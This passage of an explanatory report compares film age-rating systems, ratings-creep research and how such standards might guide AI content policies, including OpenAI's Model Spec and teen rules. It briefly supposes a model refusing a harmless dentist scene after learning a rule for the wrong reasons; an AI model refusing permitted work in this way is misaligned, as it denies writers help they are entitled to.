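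Judgement can produce more sensible results, but it is harder to predict. Channel 4 had broadcast *Wolverine* twice before with few or no complaints, and could reasonably have thought it was safe. The channel pointed out that an older code, which tied broadcast times to BBFC ratings, would apparently have let it show the uncut film at 8pm. That rule would have given the channel a clear answer, but at 8pm, an hour before the watershed, many children are still watching.

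Australia is debating this trade-off. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) describes the present wording as ambiguous and open to bias. One complaint is that raters often treat sex scenes as higher in impact if the participants are not a man and a woman. Film and games companies also worried that results depend on who is on the Board, though the review left open whether they are right. It recommended clearer definitions, more automated tools and a new PG13 category.

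The review drew on workshops, a survey of 1,000 people and talks with more than 35 expert groups. This is decent evidence that people find the guidelines vague, but it does not measure how often two raters would disagree about the same film. The Classification Board (2026) replied that the public trusts the existing standards, which it said need only minor amendments. The Board has an obvious interest in saying so, as companies do in rating their own products.

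### The same stabbing in four treatments

Suppose four films each show one man stabbing another in the stomach. In a slapstick comedy, the victim complains about his ruined shirt and carries on with his dinner. In a war drama, a stabbed soldier bleeds to death in a ruined farmhouse while his friend tries to help. In a documentary, actors recreate the attack in the style of a television news bulletin, filmed from across the street. In a horror film, a killer stalks the victim through a house and stabs him repeatedly while the camera stays close.

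The table gives the likely results, estimated from the published criteria and assuming that the film or programme contains nothing stronger.

| Treatment | BBFC | Australian film | US film | British television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick | PG | PG | PG | Possible before 9pm |
| War drama | 12A or 15 | M or MA 15+ | PG-13 or R | Probably after 9pm |
| News reconstruction | 12A | M | PG-13 | Possible before 9pm, with a warning |
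| Lingering horror | 18 | R 18+ | R or NC-17 | Well after 9pm |

Comedy and the absence of injury keep the slapstick version's rating low. The American guide allows slapstick violence at PG as long as there are no visible wounds. The knife is a problem, which a foam sword would solve in all four systems. Weapons at PG are usually unrealistic in the same guide, and the BBFC is wary of violence that children could copy. Ofcom prohibits easily imitated violence before the watershed without editorial justification, which must be strong in a programme made mainly for children.

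*1917* (2019) is a close real equivalent of the war drama. The BBFC rated it 15 partly for "bloody detail following a stabbing", severed limbs and decaying corpses. The board called the violence moderate, which is the 12A level, but the injury detail strong. The historical setting counted in the film's favour, though not enough to bring it down to a 12A. In The Independent's *1917 dares to show the consequences of violence*, the BBFC explained that viewers worry less about violence in the past, particularly if it has educational merit and shows the consequences. The BBFC gave *Dunkirk*, another intense war film, a 12A for moderate violence and sustained threat.

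So injury detail seems to raise a British rating by about one step, but *1917* also has a lot of strong language, which could have kept it at 15 anyway. The American guide suggests a similar step, since PG-13 allows some blood with little lingering detail, while evident stab wounds are typical of an R.

The realism of the news reconstruction pushes its rating up, because viewers know such things happen, but the distance, the lack of a visible wound and the shortness of the scene bring it down. Its informative purpose also helps, especially in Australia, where the Board has to consider educational merit. Ofcom also requires that simulated news leave no reasonable possibility that the audience will mistake it for real news. Even a bloodless reconstruction could break that rule, so the programme would probably need a caption.

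The horror version has almost everything that raises a rating. It is long, close and repetitive, and it dwells on pain, which the BBFC does not allow at 15. The Australian Board could refuse to classify it if they found it gratuitous and very high in impact. The genre alone does not decide the rating, however, because American raters can give "horror violence" a PG-13 if there is little or no blood.

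The same violent act moves up three steps on both the British and Australian scales, from PG to the adult category, when it is shown as lingering horror instead of slapstick. In Britain, dwelling on the victim's pain accounts for the last of those steps. Comedy and fantasy can sometimes lower a rating by one step, as they did for *The Suicide Squad*. No board publishes numerical weights for these factors. Their effects probably don't simply add up, because a joke that softens one punch may make prolonged torture seem crueller.

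### What a board has and a model lacks

A board can weigh all this because it examines a finished work, while a model asked for a stabbing scene has much less context.

| Input | Rating board | Model receiving a request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene itself | Yes, with pictures and sound | No, the model has yet to write it |
| The whole work | Yes | Only what the user supplies |
| The ending | Yes | Only if the user describes it |
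| Genre and tone | Yes | Often, from the request |
| How often such scenes occur | Yes | Only within the material supplied |
| Purpose | Mostly, from the finished work | Only the user's account of it |
| Declared audience | Usually | Only if the user or the product states it |
| Actual audience | Film boards no; Ofcom has viewing figures | Rarely |
| Earlier decisions | Yes | Only through training or instructions |
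| Colleagues to discuss it with | Usually | Not normally |

In children's films, the BBFC looks for reassurance that balances any violence or scary scenes. An AI asked to write chapter three of a novel may have no ending to check for such reassurance, because the novelist may not have decided who survives chapter thirty. The American distinction between "brief" violence, confined to a scene or two, and violence "throughout" is also hard to apply to a single request, as are Apple's categories of infrequent and frequent violence.

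A model can get some of the missing context by asking who the book is for or what happens next, although it usually can't check the answers. Unlike a rating board, which must judge a scene as the director filmed it, a model also chooses how graphic to make the scene. If it doesn't know whether the readers are children or adults, it can write a stabbing with little injury detail and offer to make it more graphic once the user explains who the readers are.

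## How stable age ratings are

If a developer tells its model to stay within PG-13, the model's limit depends on how the American film board applies that label in the future. If the board becomes more lenient, the model could too, without anyone at the company choosing this. Researchers have compared ratings over time, between countries and between film companies, and in each comparison they found similar content receiving different ratings, sometimes for good reasons.

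### American ratings since the 1980s

In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, of the Harvard School of Public Health, published a test for "ratings creep", in which the same rating comes to admit stronger content over the years. They compared the ratings of films released between 1992 and 2003 with content scores from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, which describe films in detail for parents. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004), violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

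Jack Valenti, who devised the rating system in 1968, called the study "deeply flawed". According to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, which put the sample at 1,906 films, he complained that the researchers had treated society's standards as if they never changed. In this reply, he accepted that the ratings had moved and disputed only whether they should have.

Another objection is that content scores miss context. Newspapers had given a lot of attention to a G-rated sequel that scored higher for violence, sex and swearing than its PG-rated original. Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?* pointed out that the original shows a family breaking up, which could easily upset a child more than anything in the sequel.

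The average PG-13 film can also become more violent without any change in the board's standards. Suppose a board has always given an R to anything above 6 on a ten-point scale of violence. If studios once made PG-13 films that scored 3 or 4 and now aim for 5 or 6, the average rises even though the board has been consistent. Studios have a reason to do this, since an R loses them teenage customers.

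For violence, though, the boundary between PG-13 and R seems to have moved. Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. They concluded that the board was increasingly giving a PG-13 to violent films that would once have received an R. They found no such pattern for sex, where only R-rated films had become more explicit than films from before the rating system. Thompson and Yokota found more sexual content at PG and PG-13, but they used different films and a different measure, so it is unclear whether the board also became more lenient about sex.

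The best-known figures, on gun violence, come from a 2013 paper by Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, who studied half of the 30 top-selling films of each year. Their coders divided every film into five-minute segments and recorded which ones contained violence and, for films from 1985 onwards, whether the violent segments included guns. In 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films. By 2012 they had more gun violence than R-rated films, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2013), the research institute where most of the team worked.

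The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The 2013 paper reported that gun violence in PG-13 films had "more than tripled", but three Annenberg researchers later described the same finding as "more than doubled" in *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*. They added three more years of films and found that PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R-rated ones. Bushman said in Ohio State University's *Gun use in PG-13 movies has more than tripled since 1985* (2013) that the surge had not appeared in G, PG or R-rated films.

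PG-13 films also rose from less than a third of the top 30 hits in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while R-rated films fell from 40% to 23%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017).

The coders counted how often people were shot, not how graphic the shootings were, so the gun figures don't establish that PG-13 films are now harsher than R-rated ones. PG-13 shootings tend to be bloodless, and the victims and killers are often comic-book characters. The head of the ratings board told a journalist that such violence is less realistic and "neither graphic nor brutal". The board's PG-13 standard mainly limits realistic violence, so a superhero film full of unrealistic shootings may comply with it. The gun figures therefore show that studios found a kind of violence the standard barely restricts, but they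 are weaker evidence than Nalkur's that the board stopped applying its standard.

Films in general have probably become more violent, whatever their rating. *Research shows violent dialogue in movies has increased* (Amrine, 2025) describes a search of more than 160,000 films released from 1970 to 2020 for variations of "kill" and "murder". Characters in many genres used these words more over time. A board that judges each new film against other recent ones could become more lenient without noticing.

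### How parents react to several violent clips

That possibility led the Annenberg team to test parents directly. Romer, Jamieson, Bushman and colleagues showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes of violence or sex, one after another (*Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, 2014). The scenes came from films such as *Casino Royale*, *Die Hard* and *8 Mile*, some rated PG-13, some R and some unrated. After each scene, parents gave the minimum age at which a child should see the film.

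The average minimum age parents considered suitable for violent clips fell from 16.9 after the first clip to 13.9 after the last. For sexual clips, it fell from 17.2 to 14.0. Parents saw the clips in random order, so milder scenes at the end can't explain the drop. Parents who had watched violence also became more lenient about sex, and vice versa.

In a session of about 20 minutes, one clip was enough to lower the age parents considered suitable by about a year. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014), Romer suggested that the film board's raters, who are also parents, might become desensitised in the same way, so a second viewing might turn an R into a PG-13 even if the studio had cut nothing.

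This is a plausible explanation for ratings creep, but the experiment did not test raters or show how long the effect lasts. Some parents may simply have changed how they used the scale, deciding after several similar scenes that the first had not been so unusual. Raters watch whole films and discuss them with colleagues, which might correct such errors or spread them.

The effect also proved fragile. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four 90-second clips of gun violence with any blood and suffering removed. Half the parents saw violence that earlier viewers had judged justified, such as a father rescuing his daughter, and half saw violence that seemed less justified. This time the age parents considered suitable did not drop sharply, and the parents became more upset as they watched instead of growing numb.

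Parents who saw justified violence became somewhat more willing to let their own child watch. The researchers concluded that parents had come to accept the shooting as normal because the characters seemed to have good reasons for it. They also noted that parents in this study were more lenient from the start and saw fewer clips than those in the earlier study.

The two experiments are decent evidence that recent viewing can influence an age judgement, but they don't establish that it caused thirty years of ratings creep. They also give anyone building a test set for an AI model a reason to shuffle the scenes and not ask one person to rate hundreds in a row.

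### British films that moved up

The BBFC sometimes rates the same film twice, which allows a cleaner test of stability than the American studies do. When a distributor resubmits an old title, the board applies its current guidelines.

*Mary Poppins* was rated U from 1964 until February 2024, when the BBFC raised it to PG before a cinema re-release for the film's 60th anniversary. The BBFC did so because a retired sailor in the film twice says "Hottentots", an outdated racist term for a people of southern Africa. Under the board's guidelines, discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless it is clearly disapproved of, and according to its minutes, the BBFC found no such disapproval in *Mary Poppins*.

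The BBFC's notes on *Mary Poppins* from 2013 and 2024 are almost identical, and both mention a sailor's use of the same discriminatory word. In 2013 the board passed the film at U, as containing nothing likely to offend or harm, but in 2024 it raised the rating to PG.

Several other films have changed rating, mostly upwards. The BBFC's *110 years of classifying content* (2023) gives *Watership Down* as an example, and the BBFC's *Classifying content during COVID-19* describes changes in both directions. *Bond Reclassified* (2012), on the James Bond fan site MI6-HQ, quotes the board's explanation for *Diamonds Are Forever*. The board no longer thought a scene in which Bond strangles a woman with her own bikini top was suitable at PG. It also objected to an aggressive use of "bitch" and the comic stereotyping of gay characters.

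| Film | Earlier rating | Later rating | Year of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mary Poppins* | U | PG | 2024 |
| *Watership Down* | U | PG | 2022 |
| *Rocky* | PG | 12A | 2020 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | PG | 12A | 2020 |
| *The Karate Kid* | 15 | 12A | 2020 |
| *Diamonds Are Forever* | PG | 12 | 2012 |
| *Jaws* | PG | 12A | By 2012 |

This list is a biased sample of old films, because the board re-rates a film only when a distributor resubmits it, and newspapers take more interest in a stricter rating for a children's classic than in a milder one for a forgotten thriller. MI6-HQ believed in 2012 that older films more often moved to a lower rating, as attitudes to swearing and violence relaxed. Still, the cases show that British standards have not moved in a single direction.

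Films that nobody resubmits keep their old ratings. During the consultation for the BBFC's 2024 guidelines, focus groups unanimously found the violence in *From Russia With Love* too intense for a PG. They also objected to a scene in *Goldfinger* that audiences would now regard as sexual assault. The BBFC's chief executive told The Press and Journal that both films would need a 12A, but that the board would change their ratings only if they were released again. The BBFC's *Goldfinger* record lists no rating of the film itself after 2004, although a new disc edition went on sale in June 2025.

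British age ratings were set in different years under different standards. The BBFC's website lists both *Goldfinger* and the 2024 version of *Mary Poppins* as PG, but *Goldfinger*'s rating reflects the standards of 2004. A developer that used every PG film in the catalogue to teach a model what PG allows would include some content that the BBFC no longer accepts at PG.

### Whether public opinion moved too

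Valenti's defence of the American board would be sound if parents' views changed first and the ratings followed. A rating that never changed would slowly stop reflecting the views of the people who rely on it. The case for anchoring AI content policies to these ratings depends on whether someone can show that parents' views changed before the ratings did.

In Britain, it is often possible to tell whether an old rating still matches public opinion, because the board consults the public, publishes new guidelines and then re-rates films under them. The unanimous verdict on *From Russia With Love* is evidence that its old rating no longer did. The evidence on *Mary Poppins* is thinner, because the board applied a general rule about discriminatory language, and the minutes mention opinion pieces on both sides but no survey about the film.

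American evidence is harder to interpret. Romer and colleagues cite surveys in which parents had become more accepting of film violence, which supports Valenti. But parents may have become more accepting because PG-13 films had accustomed them to it. If raters then consult parents' current views, the board and the public can each make the other more lenient, even though every new rating accurately reflects opinion at the time.

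The American ratings board continues to survey parents. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) states that the board wants its framework to reflect parents' views and that the survey makes no assumptions about the present system. The best check on drift would be to show the same scenes to a new group of parents every ten years, ideally parents who seldom watch films. If they choose the same ages as earlier groups while the board gives milder ratings, the board's standards have changed without a change in parents' views.

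### The same films in different countries

In 2014, Price, Palsson and Gentile examined how countries weigh violence, sex and profanity when they give a film a mature rating. They used ratings for over 1,000 films, again with content scores from Screen It! or Kids-in-Mind. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Scandinavian countries gave the most weight to violence and the least to sex. The United States and Asia gave the most weight to sex.

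The film researcher Stephen Follows found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Which countries care most about violence in movies?*, which covers 5,918 films released from 2000 to 2023 and ratings from 44 countries. He numbered each country's ratings from 1 for the mildest upward, then calculated how closely they rose with the amount of violence. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.72 in Finland, 0.71 in Sweden and 0.68 in Denmark, compared with 0.54 in Canada and 0.50 in the United Kingdom. It was lowest in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, at 0.37.

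For sexual content, Follows's *Which countries care most about sex in movies?* reports 0.53 for Ireland, 0.44 for the United Kingdom and 0.28 for France and Germany.

Low correlations, which Follows takes as a possible sign of leniency, can have other causes. If a country gives high ratings mainly because of sex or religion, its ratings will correlate less with violence even if it is strict about violence too. Some countries may also have rated a cut version. Follows built the content measures partly from rating bodies' own information, including that of the American and British ones, so the correlations for those two countries may be too high. The broad contrast between Scandinavia and the rest is more believable because Price and colleagues also found it, using other data.

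These differences probably reflect public opinion more than careless rating. The Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015) reported that sex and nudity concerned American parents most, well ahead of violence and most bad language. American raters' strictness about sex roughly matches those concerns. Price and colleagues nevertheless call the American weighting puzzling, since the evidence that screen content harms children is strongest for violence.

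For a novelist using an AI model, the country whose ratings it follows could matter more than the age category. A crime story for teenagers might contain a brutal beating, a tender sex scene and a lot of swearing. A model calibrated to American ratings would probably restrict the sex and swearing most, while one calibrated to Swedish ratings would probably restrict the beating more, even though both would be following an established national standard.

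### Whose film it is

Raters may be influenced by who distributes a film, which parents have no reason to care about. *The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) compared American films with similar content and found that those from members of the Motion Picture Association (MPA) received milder ratings than those from independents. Films with well-connected producers and directors also received milder ratings, while directors with a history of R-rated films tended to get stricter ratings for the same content.

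A study of 2,404 films scored by Kids-in-Mind found that, among films on the border between PG-13 and R, those from big studios were 26% less likely to get the R, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*. If an independent film had a 50% chance of an R, a comparable studio film would have a chance of about 37%. Sorenson gave a larger figure in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), saying that a film with moderate sex and violence "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent company distributed it.

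Much depends on such decisions. In the same sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated ones.

The researchers suggested that powerful companies might influence the board, that a famous name might make a film seem more respectable, or that raters might expect certain directors to make certain kinds of film. As an example, Sorenson compared *Lost in Translation*, an independent film rated R, with *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy rated PG-13 that Sorenson considered equally risqué.

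Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. The Kids-in-Mind scores are detailed, but two films with the same score can still differ in tone, which boards are supposed to consider. Large studios can also spend more on re-editing a scene until it just meets the standard. The study was observational, so it can't rule out these explanations. Still, the MPA helps run the rating system and its members seem to do better under it, which is a reason for developers to be cautious about treating borderline American decisions as neutral.

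A chatbot has no distributor, so this bias would affect it indirectly, through the examples its developer chooses. Most people describing a typical PG-13 film will think of blockbusters, which mostly come from big studios, and a developer choosing well-known examples would probably do the same. The model would then learn a more lenient PG-13 standard than independent filmmakers always get.

### Where other parents would set the age

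A rating system can be stable and still put films in the wrong category. To check whether it does, researchers have to ask parents who do not work for the ratings board. In 2018, Romer and colleagues asked such parents what age would suit each of the bloodless gun scenes in their study.

Most parents chose a minimum viewing age above 13. One estimate was for a fairly permissive family, with a 14-year-old child and a 40-year-old parent who had already seen the film. That parent would accept justified gun violence from 15 and less justified gun violence from about 16. Parents who went to the cinema very often put the age closer to 13.

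Those answers do not quite contradict the board. A PG-13 rating does not mean that a film suits every 13-year-old, and the next category, R, restricts under-17s, so a film that parents consider right for 15-year-olds has to go into one or the other. The researchers suggested that the board add something more precise. Britain already has a 15 rating, and Australia has ratings for about the same age.

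The test was also limited because parents saw only 90 seconds of each film, from a violent part the researchers had chosen. Parents who had already seen the whole film set the age less than a quarter of a year lower, so the missing context may not have mattered much. Two of the eight films were originally rated R, but their clips left out the blood that helped earn that rating.

AI developers should therefore avoid converting rating labels directly into age cutoffs. A policy that gave every 13-year-old access to anything allowed in a PG-13 film would be more permissive than most of these parents wanted, and more permissive than the rating itself, which leaves the decision to a parent.

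### What a PG-13 model would have allowed in 1985

If a chatbot had existed in 1985 and followed PG-13, a novelist might have asked it for a 22-chapter thriller with a level of gun violence that suited the rating. The 22 chapters match the 22 five-minute segments into which the Annenberg coders divided *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, a PG-13 film from 2013. In nine of those segments, one character shot another.

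A model that copied *G.I. Joe* could have a shooting in nine chapters. The 1985 equivalent would be fewer than three chapters if gun violence in PG-13 films has more than tripled since then, or at most four if it has only more than doubled. *G.I. Joe* is probably more violent than the average PG-13 film, so the ratio between the two years is more informative than the chapter counts.

The difference might be small for a single page, because a bloodless shooting could appear in a PG-13 film in either period. Much of the increase in gun violence is in how often it appears, which matters over a whole novel. But Nalkur and colleagues measured how explicit violence was and concluded that some material had moved from R to PG-13, so the later model could probably also describe an individual fight somewhat more explicitly.

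Studies of sexual content conflict, so it is less clear that the model would have changed at all in how it handled sex. The board's counting rule limits only the harsher sexual swear words, so the rise in profanity that Thompson and Yokota found could have come largely from milder words. A novelist using the model might have noticed more insults in the dialogue but hardly any more uses of "fuck".

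If a model's instructions mention PG-13 without explaining it, the model has to rely on what its training text associates with the label. That text presumably includes discussion of films from every year since 1984, so the model would apply a mixture of old and new standards that no ratings board ever used.

### Fixing the standard at a date

A developer can avoid some of this instability by naming a particular edition of a standard, as programmers do when they specify which version of a library their software needs. For example, a policy that cites the BBFC's guidelines as published in 2024, rather than whatever the BBFC currently allows at 15, won't change when the BBFC revises its guidelines.

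A fixed snapshot of the rating standards is easier to test. Because the standard stays the same, a developer who sees the model refuse more scenes this month than last month knows that the model changed. Writers also get the same answer in March as in January. But the snapshot becomes outdated as attitudes change, and a company may be tempted to keep an old edition because it is more lenient.

A live link keeps the policy current, but the company gives up some control, and results can change abruptly. An evaluator who used *Mary Poppins* as an example of dialogue suitable for a U would have accepted the sailor's line from a model in January 2024 and had to reject the same line by March.

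The risk of a live link depends on the board. The BBFC announces changes to its written standards, and in 2024 it gave about six weeks' notice before they took effect. A developer could use that time to run old test scenes against the new guidelines and decide which changes to adopt. ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* reported that *The Mitchells vs the Machines* might move from U to PG because focus groups found its violence too frightening for very young viewers, and that the recent film about Bob Marley would drop from 15 to 12A because of the cultural setting of its cannabis use and its anti-violence message.

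The increase in violence in PG-13 films came without a comparable announcement. Thompson and Yokota identified it afterwards by studying more than a decade of films. If a model's content policy were continuously updated to match the American board's decisions, the model could therefore become slightly more permissive each year, with no single change large enough to prompt a review.

A dated standard with a scheduled review seems the better choice for most developers. Each test scene should be labelled with the country, year and guideline edition of its rating, so that nobody takes the PG for *Goldfinger* as an example of current standards. For American ratings, the developer would also have to commission its own check every few years by showing the same scenes to parents who had not seen them before.

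## How software applies a content policy or an age rating

A developer that adopts a particular edition of a standard, such as the BBFC's 2024 guidelines, still needs software to decide how it applies to each passage, usually within seconds and without anyone checking the decision. AI developers already use software to apply their own content policies, and app stores and streaming services use it to apply age ratings.

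### From a written rule to an answer

A novelist might ask ChatGPT for a scene in which a gangster tortures an informer. Under OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, the model should not produce extreme gore, except in artistic and certain other contexts. That wording leaves unclear whether a broken finger is extreme, or whether one scene without the rest of the novel counts as art.

Many rules in the Model Spec come with short sample requests that narrow the rule's meaning, each followed by an answer that follows the rule and often by one that breaks it. OpenAI includes only a few of these examples and picks hard requests near an important boundary, much as the BBFC picked borderline clips for its consultation. Larger test suites cover the less common cases.

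The developer then trains the model to prefer answers that comply with the policy. One technique, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the written rules before it replies. OpenAI considers such techniques helpful but incomplete, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained to avoid scenes that dwell on pain might instead learn to avoid scenes that mention pliers, and then refuse a harmless scene in a dentist's surgery.

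A moderation classifier learns from thousands of passages that people, or another model, have labeled as violent or not violent. It then scores new passages, typically from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the score above which the software blocks a passage. If that threshold is 0.8, the software allows a passage that scores 0.79 and blocks one that scores 0.81, even if no reader could tell which was more violent.

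When software applies a content policy, the result can be a refusal, a full answer or something in between, such as a warning or a milder scene. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its preferred style of refusal in September 2025 to "safe completion", in which the model is more open about the limit and helps as far as it can. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model explains that it can't write explicit sex and offers a "non-graphic but still steamy" version.

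Developers can test whether a model follows the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. It reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the improvement came from grading the older models against rules written after their release. *SpecEval* (2025) also tests models against their makers' specifications, with other models as judges. Using models as judges makes large tests affordable, but a judge that misreads "extreme gore" in the same way as the tested model will approve that model's mistakes. A perfect score would show that the model follows OpenAI's rule, but not that the rule suits readers of any particular age.

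### The Model Spec's three tiers

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) divides disallowed content into three tiers, which differ mainly in the exceptions they allow.

| Tier | Examples | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, including in fiction or when editing a user's text |
| Restricted | Instructions for making weapons or drugs; private personal data; political messages aimed at a particular group | Only when transforming text the user has supplied |
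| Sensitive | Erotica; extreme gore; hateful or extremist material | In suitable contexts, or when transforming text the user has supplied |

The prohibited tier has only one entry. The model may still engage with the subject in non-graphic educational discussions or when someone describes their own experience of abuse.

The restricted tier has no exception for art. The model can write a novelist a chapter set in a methamphetamine lab, but it must leave out precise quantities, temperatures and timings. Australia's film guidelines set a similar limit on detailed instruction in crime or drug use. The rating guidelines do not cover most of the other restricted material, such as private telephone numbers.

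For sensitive content, the acceptable contexts vary by subject. The rule on erotica and gore lists scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. The rule on hateful content lists critical, analytical and educational ones, and the rule on extremism lists news reporting, historical analysis and education. The last two don't list fiction, so a novelist who asks for a convincing speech by a racist politician has less explicit protection than one who asks for a gory scene. The BBFC considers whether a film's overall treatment of racism is disapproving, a test that is easier to apply to a story.

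Users can also paste in text and ask the model to translate, summarise or correct it, even if the model would not have written it. The user must supply the text itself, not just a title or link, and the model must not add new disallowed detail. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a passage gains little dangerous ability from having its grammar corrected.

This exception matters when testing a model with rated works. Asking the model to paraphrase a pasted scene from an 18-rated script tests the rule on transformation, while asking for a new scene of the same strength tests the rule on gore. A model could correctly agree to the first and decline the second, so an average of the two results would be meaningless.

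The tiers also map poorly onto a rating ladder. The BBFC describes what changes at each step from U to 18, while the Model Spec has one main boundary for adults, with exceptions. The Model Spec does not specify how much blood makes gore extreme, and both worked examples under its rule on erotica and gore are about sex.

OpenAI can change its rule on erotica and gore more easily than some of its other rules. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has ranked instructions in five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule, which nobody can override in any conversation. The rule on erotica and gore is one level down, at system. Users and outside developers still can't override it, but OpenAI could presumably relax it for some customers through its own system-level instructions.

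OpenAI's release notes list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both summaries focus on teenagers, and neither mentions a change to the tiers.

### Teenagers and "adult mode"

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. They commit the company to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging support from people offline, treating teenagers as neither children nor adults, and being clear about what to expect. The model should take extra care with subjects including self-harm, sexual roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

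Some limits for teenagers don't depend on how graphic the content is. According to CDO Magazine, the model should avoid first-person sexual or violent roleplay with teenagers, even if it is not graphic or is presented as fictional or educational. A sword fight that would be rated PG in a film could therefore be off limits if the teenager plays one of the fighters. A ratings board's severity scale could not produce that result, because the limit depends more on the teenager's part in the scene than on what the scene depicts.

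The principles also apply one standard to users aged 13 to 17, whereas British film ratings separate 12-year-olds from 15-year-olds. A standard cautious enough for a 13-year-old will probably seem overcautious to a 17-year-old.

In August 2026 OpenAI turned these rules into a separate experience, ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Under the updated rules, the model must also not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI has begun publishing the results of under-18 tests on subjects including violence and sexual content. These tests measure models against OpenAI's own standards for teenagers, not a rating board's.

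ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a rating control is a setting described in OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. It makes the model more cautious about gore, roleplay, risky challenges and extreme dieting. It is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off themselves, although a parent with a linked account may be able to. Adults can turn it on. The setting is either on or off, so a parent can't use it to allow what a 15-rated film would show while blocking what an 18-rated one would. OpenAI warns that it does not guarantee that every response will be suitable.

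OpenAI has also considered loosening its content limits for adults. Its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, had a general rule against content that was not safe for work (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The company later said it was exploring a "grown-up mode" that would allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025. In March 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* reported that the company had delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotic content remained.

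OpenAI had trouble checking users' ages, a job that film boards leave to cinemas. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company's age-checking system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors could have reached content meant for adults. OpenAI's advisers on well-being also unanimously opposed Adult Mode, so the company might have halted it even with better age checks.

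### Probability and severity

Even a developer that knows the user's age has to measure how strong a passage is, but many moderation classifiers estimate only the probability that it belongs to a category such as violence. In a well-calibrated classifier, a score of 0.96 means that people would label about 96 out of 100 passages with that score as violent, but it doesn't measure how violent they would find each passage.

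Consider two sentences from imaginary novels:

- "The sheriff fired, and the outlaw clutched his chest and toppled into the horse trough."
- "He let the boy choose which of his sisters would go without water, as he had the night before."

A classifier might score the first at 0.96 for violence because it has a gun, a shot and a body, and the second at 0.35 because it has no weapon, blow or wound. Yet the first could appear in a family western, while the second describes the torture of children and would probably need a much higher rating if a film made it into a scene.

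These scores are invented, but they show why no threshold would block the torture and allow the western. At a threshold of 0.8, the software blocks the western and allows the torture. To block the torture, the developer would have to lower the threshold below 0.35, which would also block the western and most other adventure stories. The classifier hasn't malfunctioned, because people would agree more readily that the first sentence is violent.

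Scoring severity is closer to what a rating board does, but the developer needs labels that grade passages as mild, moderate or strong. These take longer to collect than yes-or-no labels and cause more disagreement. The two sentences might then score 1 and 5 on a scale of 0 to 7.

Commercial filters have offered both probability and severity ratings. In 2025, the safety settings in Google's Gemini programming interface used the probability that content was harmful, rated from negligible to high, while Google's cloud platform for businesses also gave severity scores. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety graded text by severity from 0 to 7, often simplified to four levels from safe to high. A severity scale like Microsoft's is a better starting point for matching a filter to age ratings, since its levels at least rise in the same direction as a rating board's.

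A filter's severity scores and a ratings board's age ratings don't automatically rise at the same points. A company's labellers follow its own definition of "medium" violence, which may fall anywhere between a 12A and an 18. To align the two, a developer would have to run a large set of rated scenes through the filter and see which scores scenes with each rating tend to get. If most 15-rated scenes scored 3 or 4 and most 18-rated ones scored 5 or more, a limit between 4 and 5 would be reasonable. If the two groups overlapped heavily, no limit would reproduce the board's decisions.

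Some overlap is likely because these filters usually score a short piece of text or a single image. A filter could score the fountain scene in *Wonka* as a serious assault if the comedy that kept it at PG was outside the passage being scored.

### Software that assigns age ratings

Some software produces age ratings directly, though most of it relies on people to describe the content first. The largest examples are the questionnaires that the International Age Rating Coalition and Apple use. Identical answers always produce the same rating, so any error comes from the answers or the rules.

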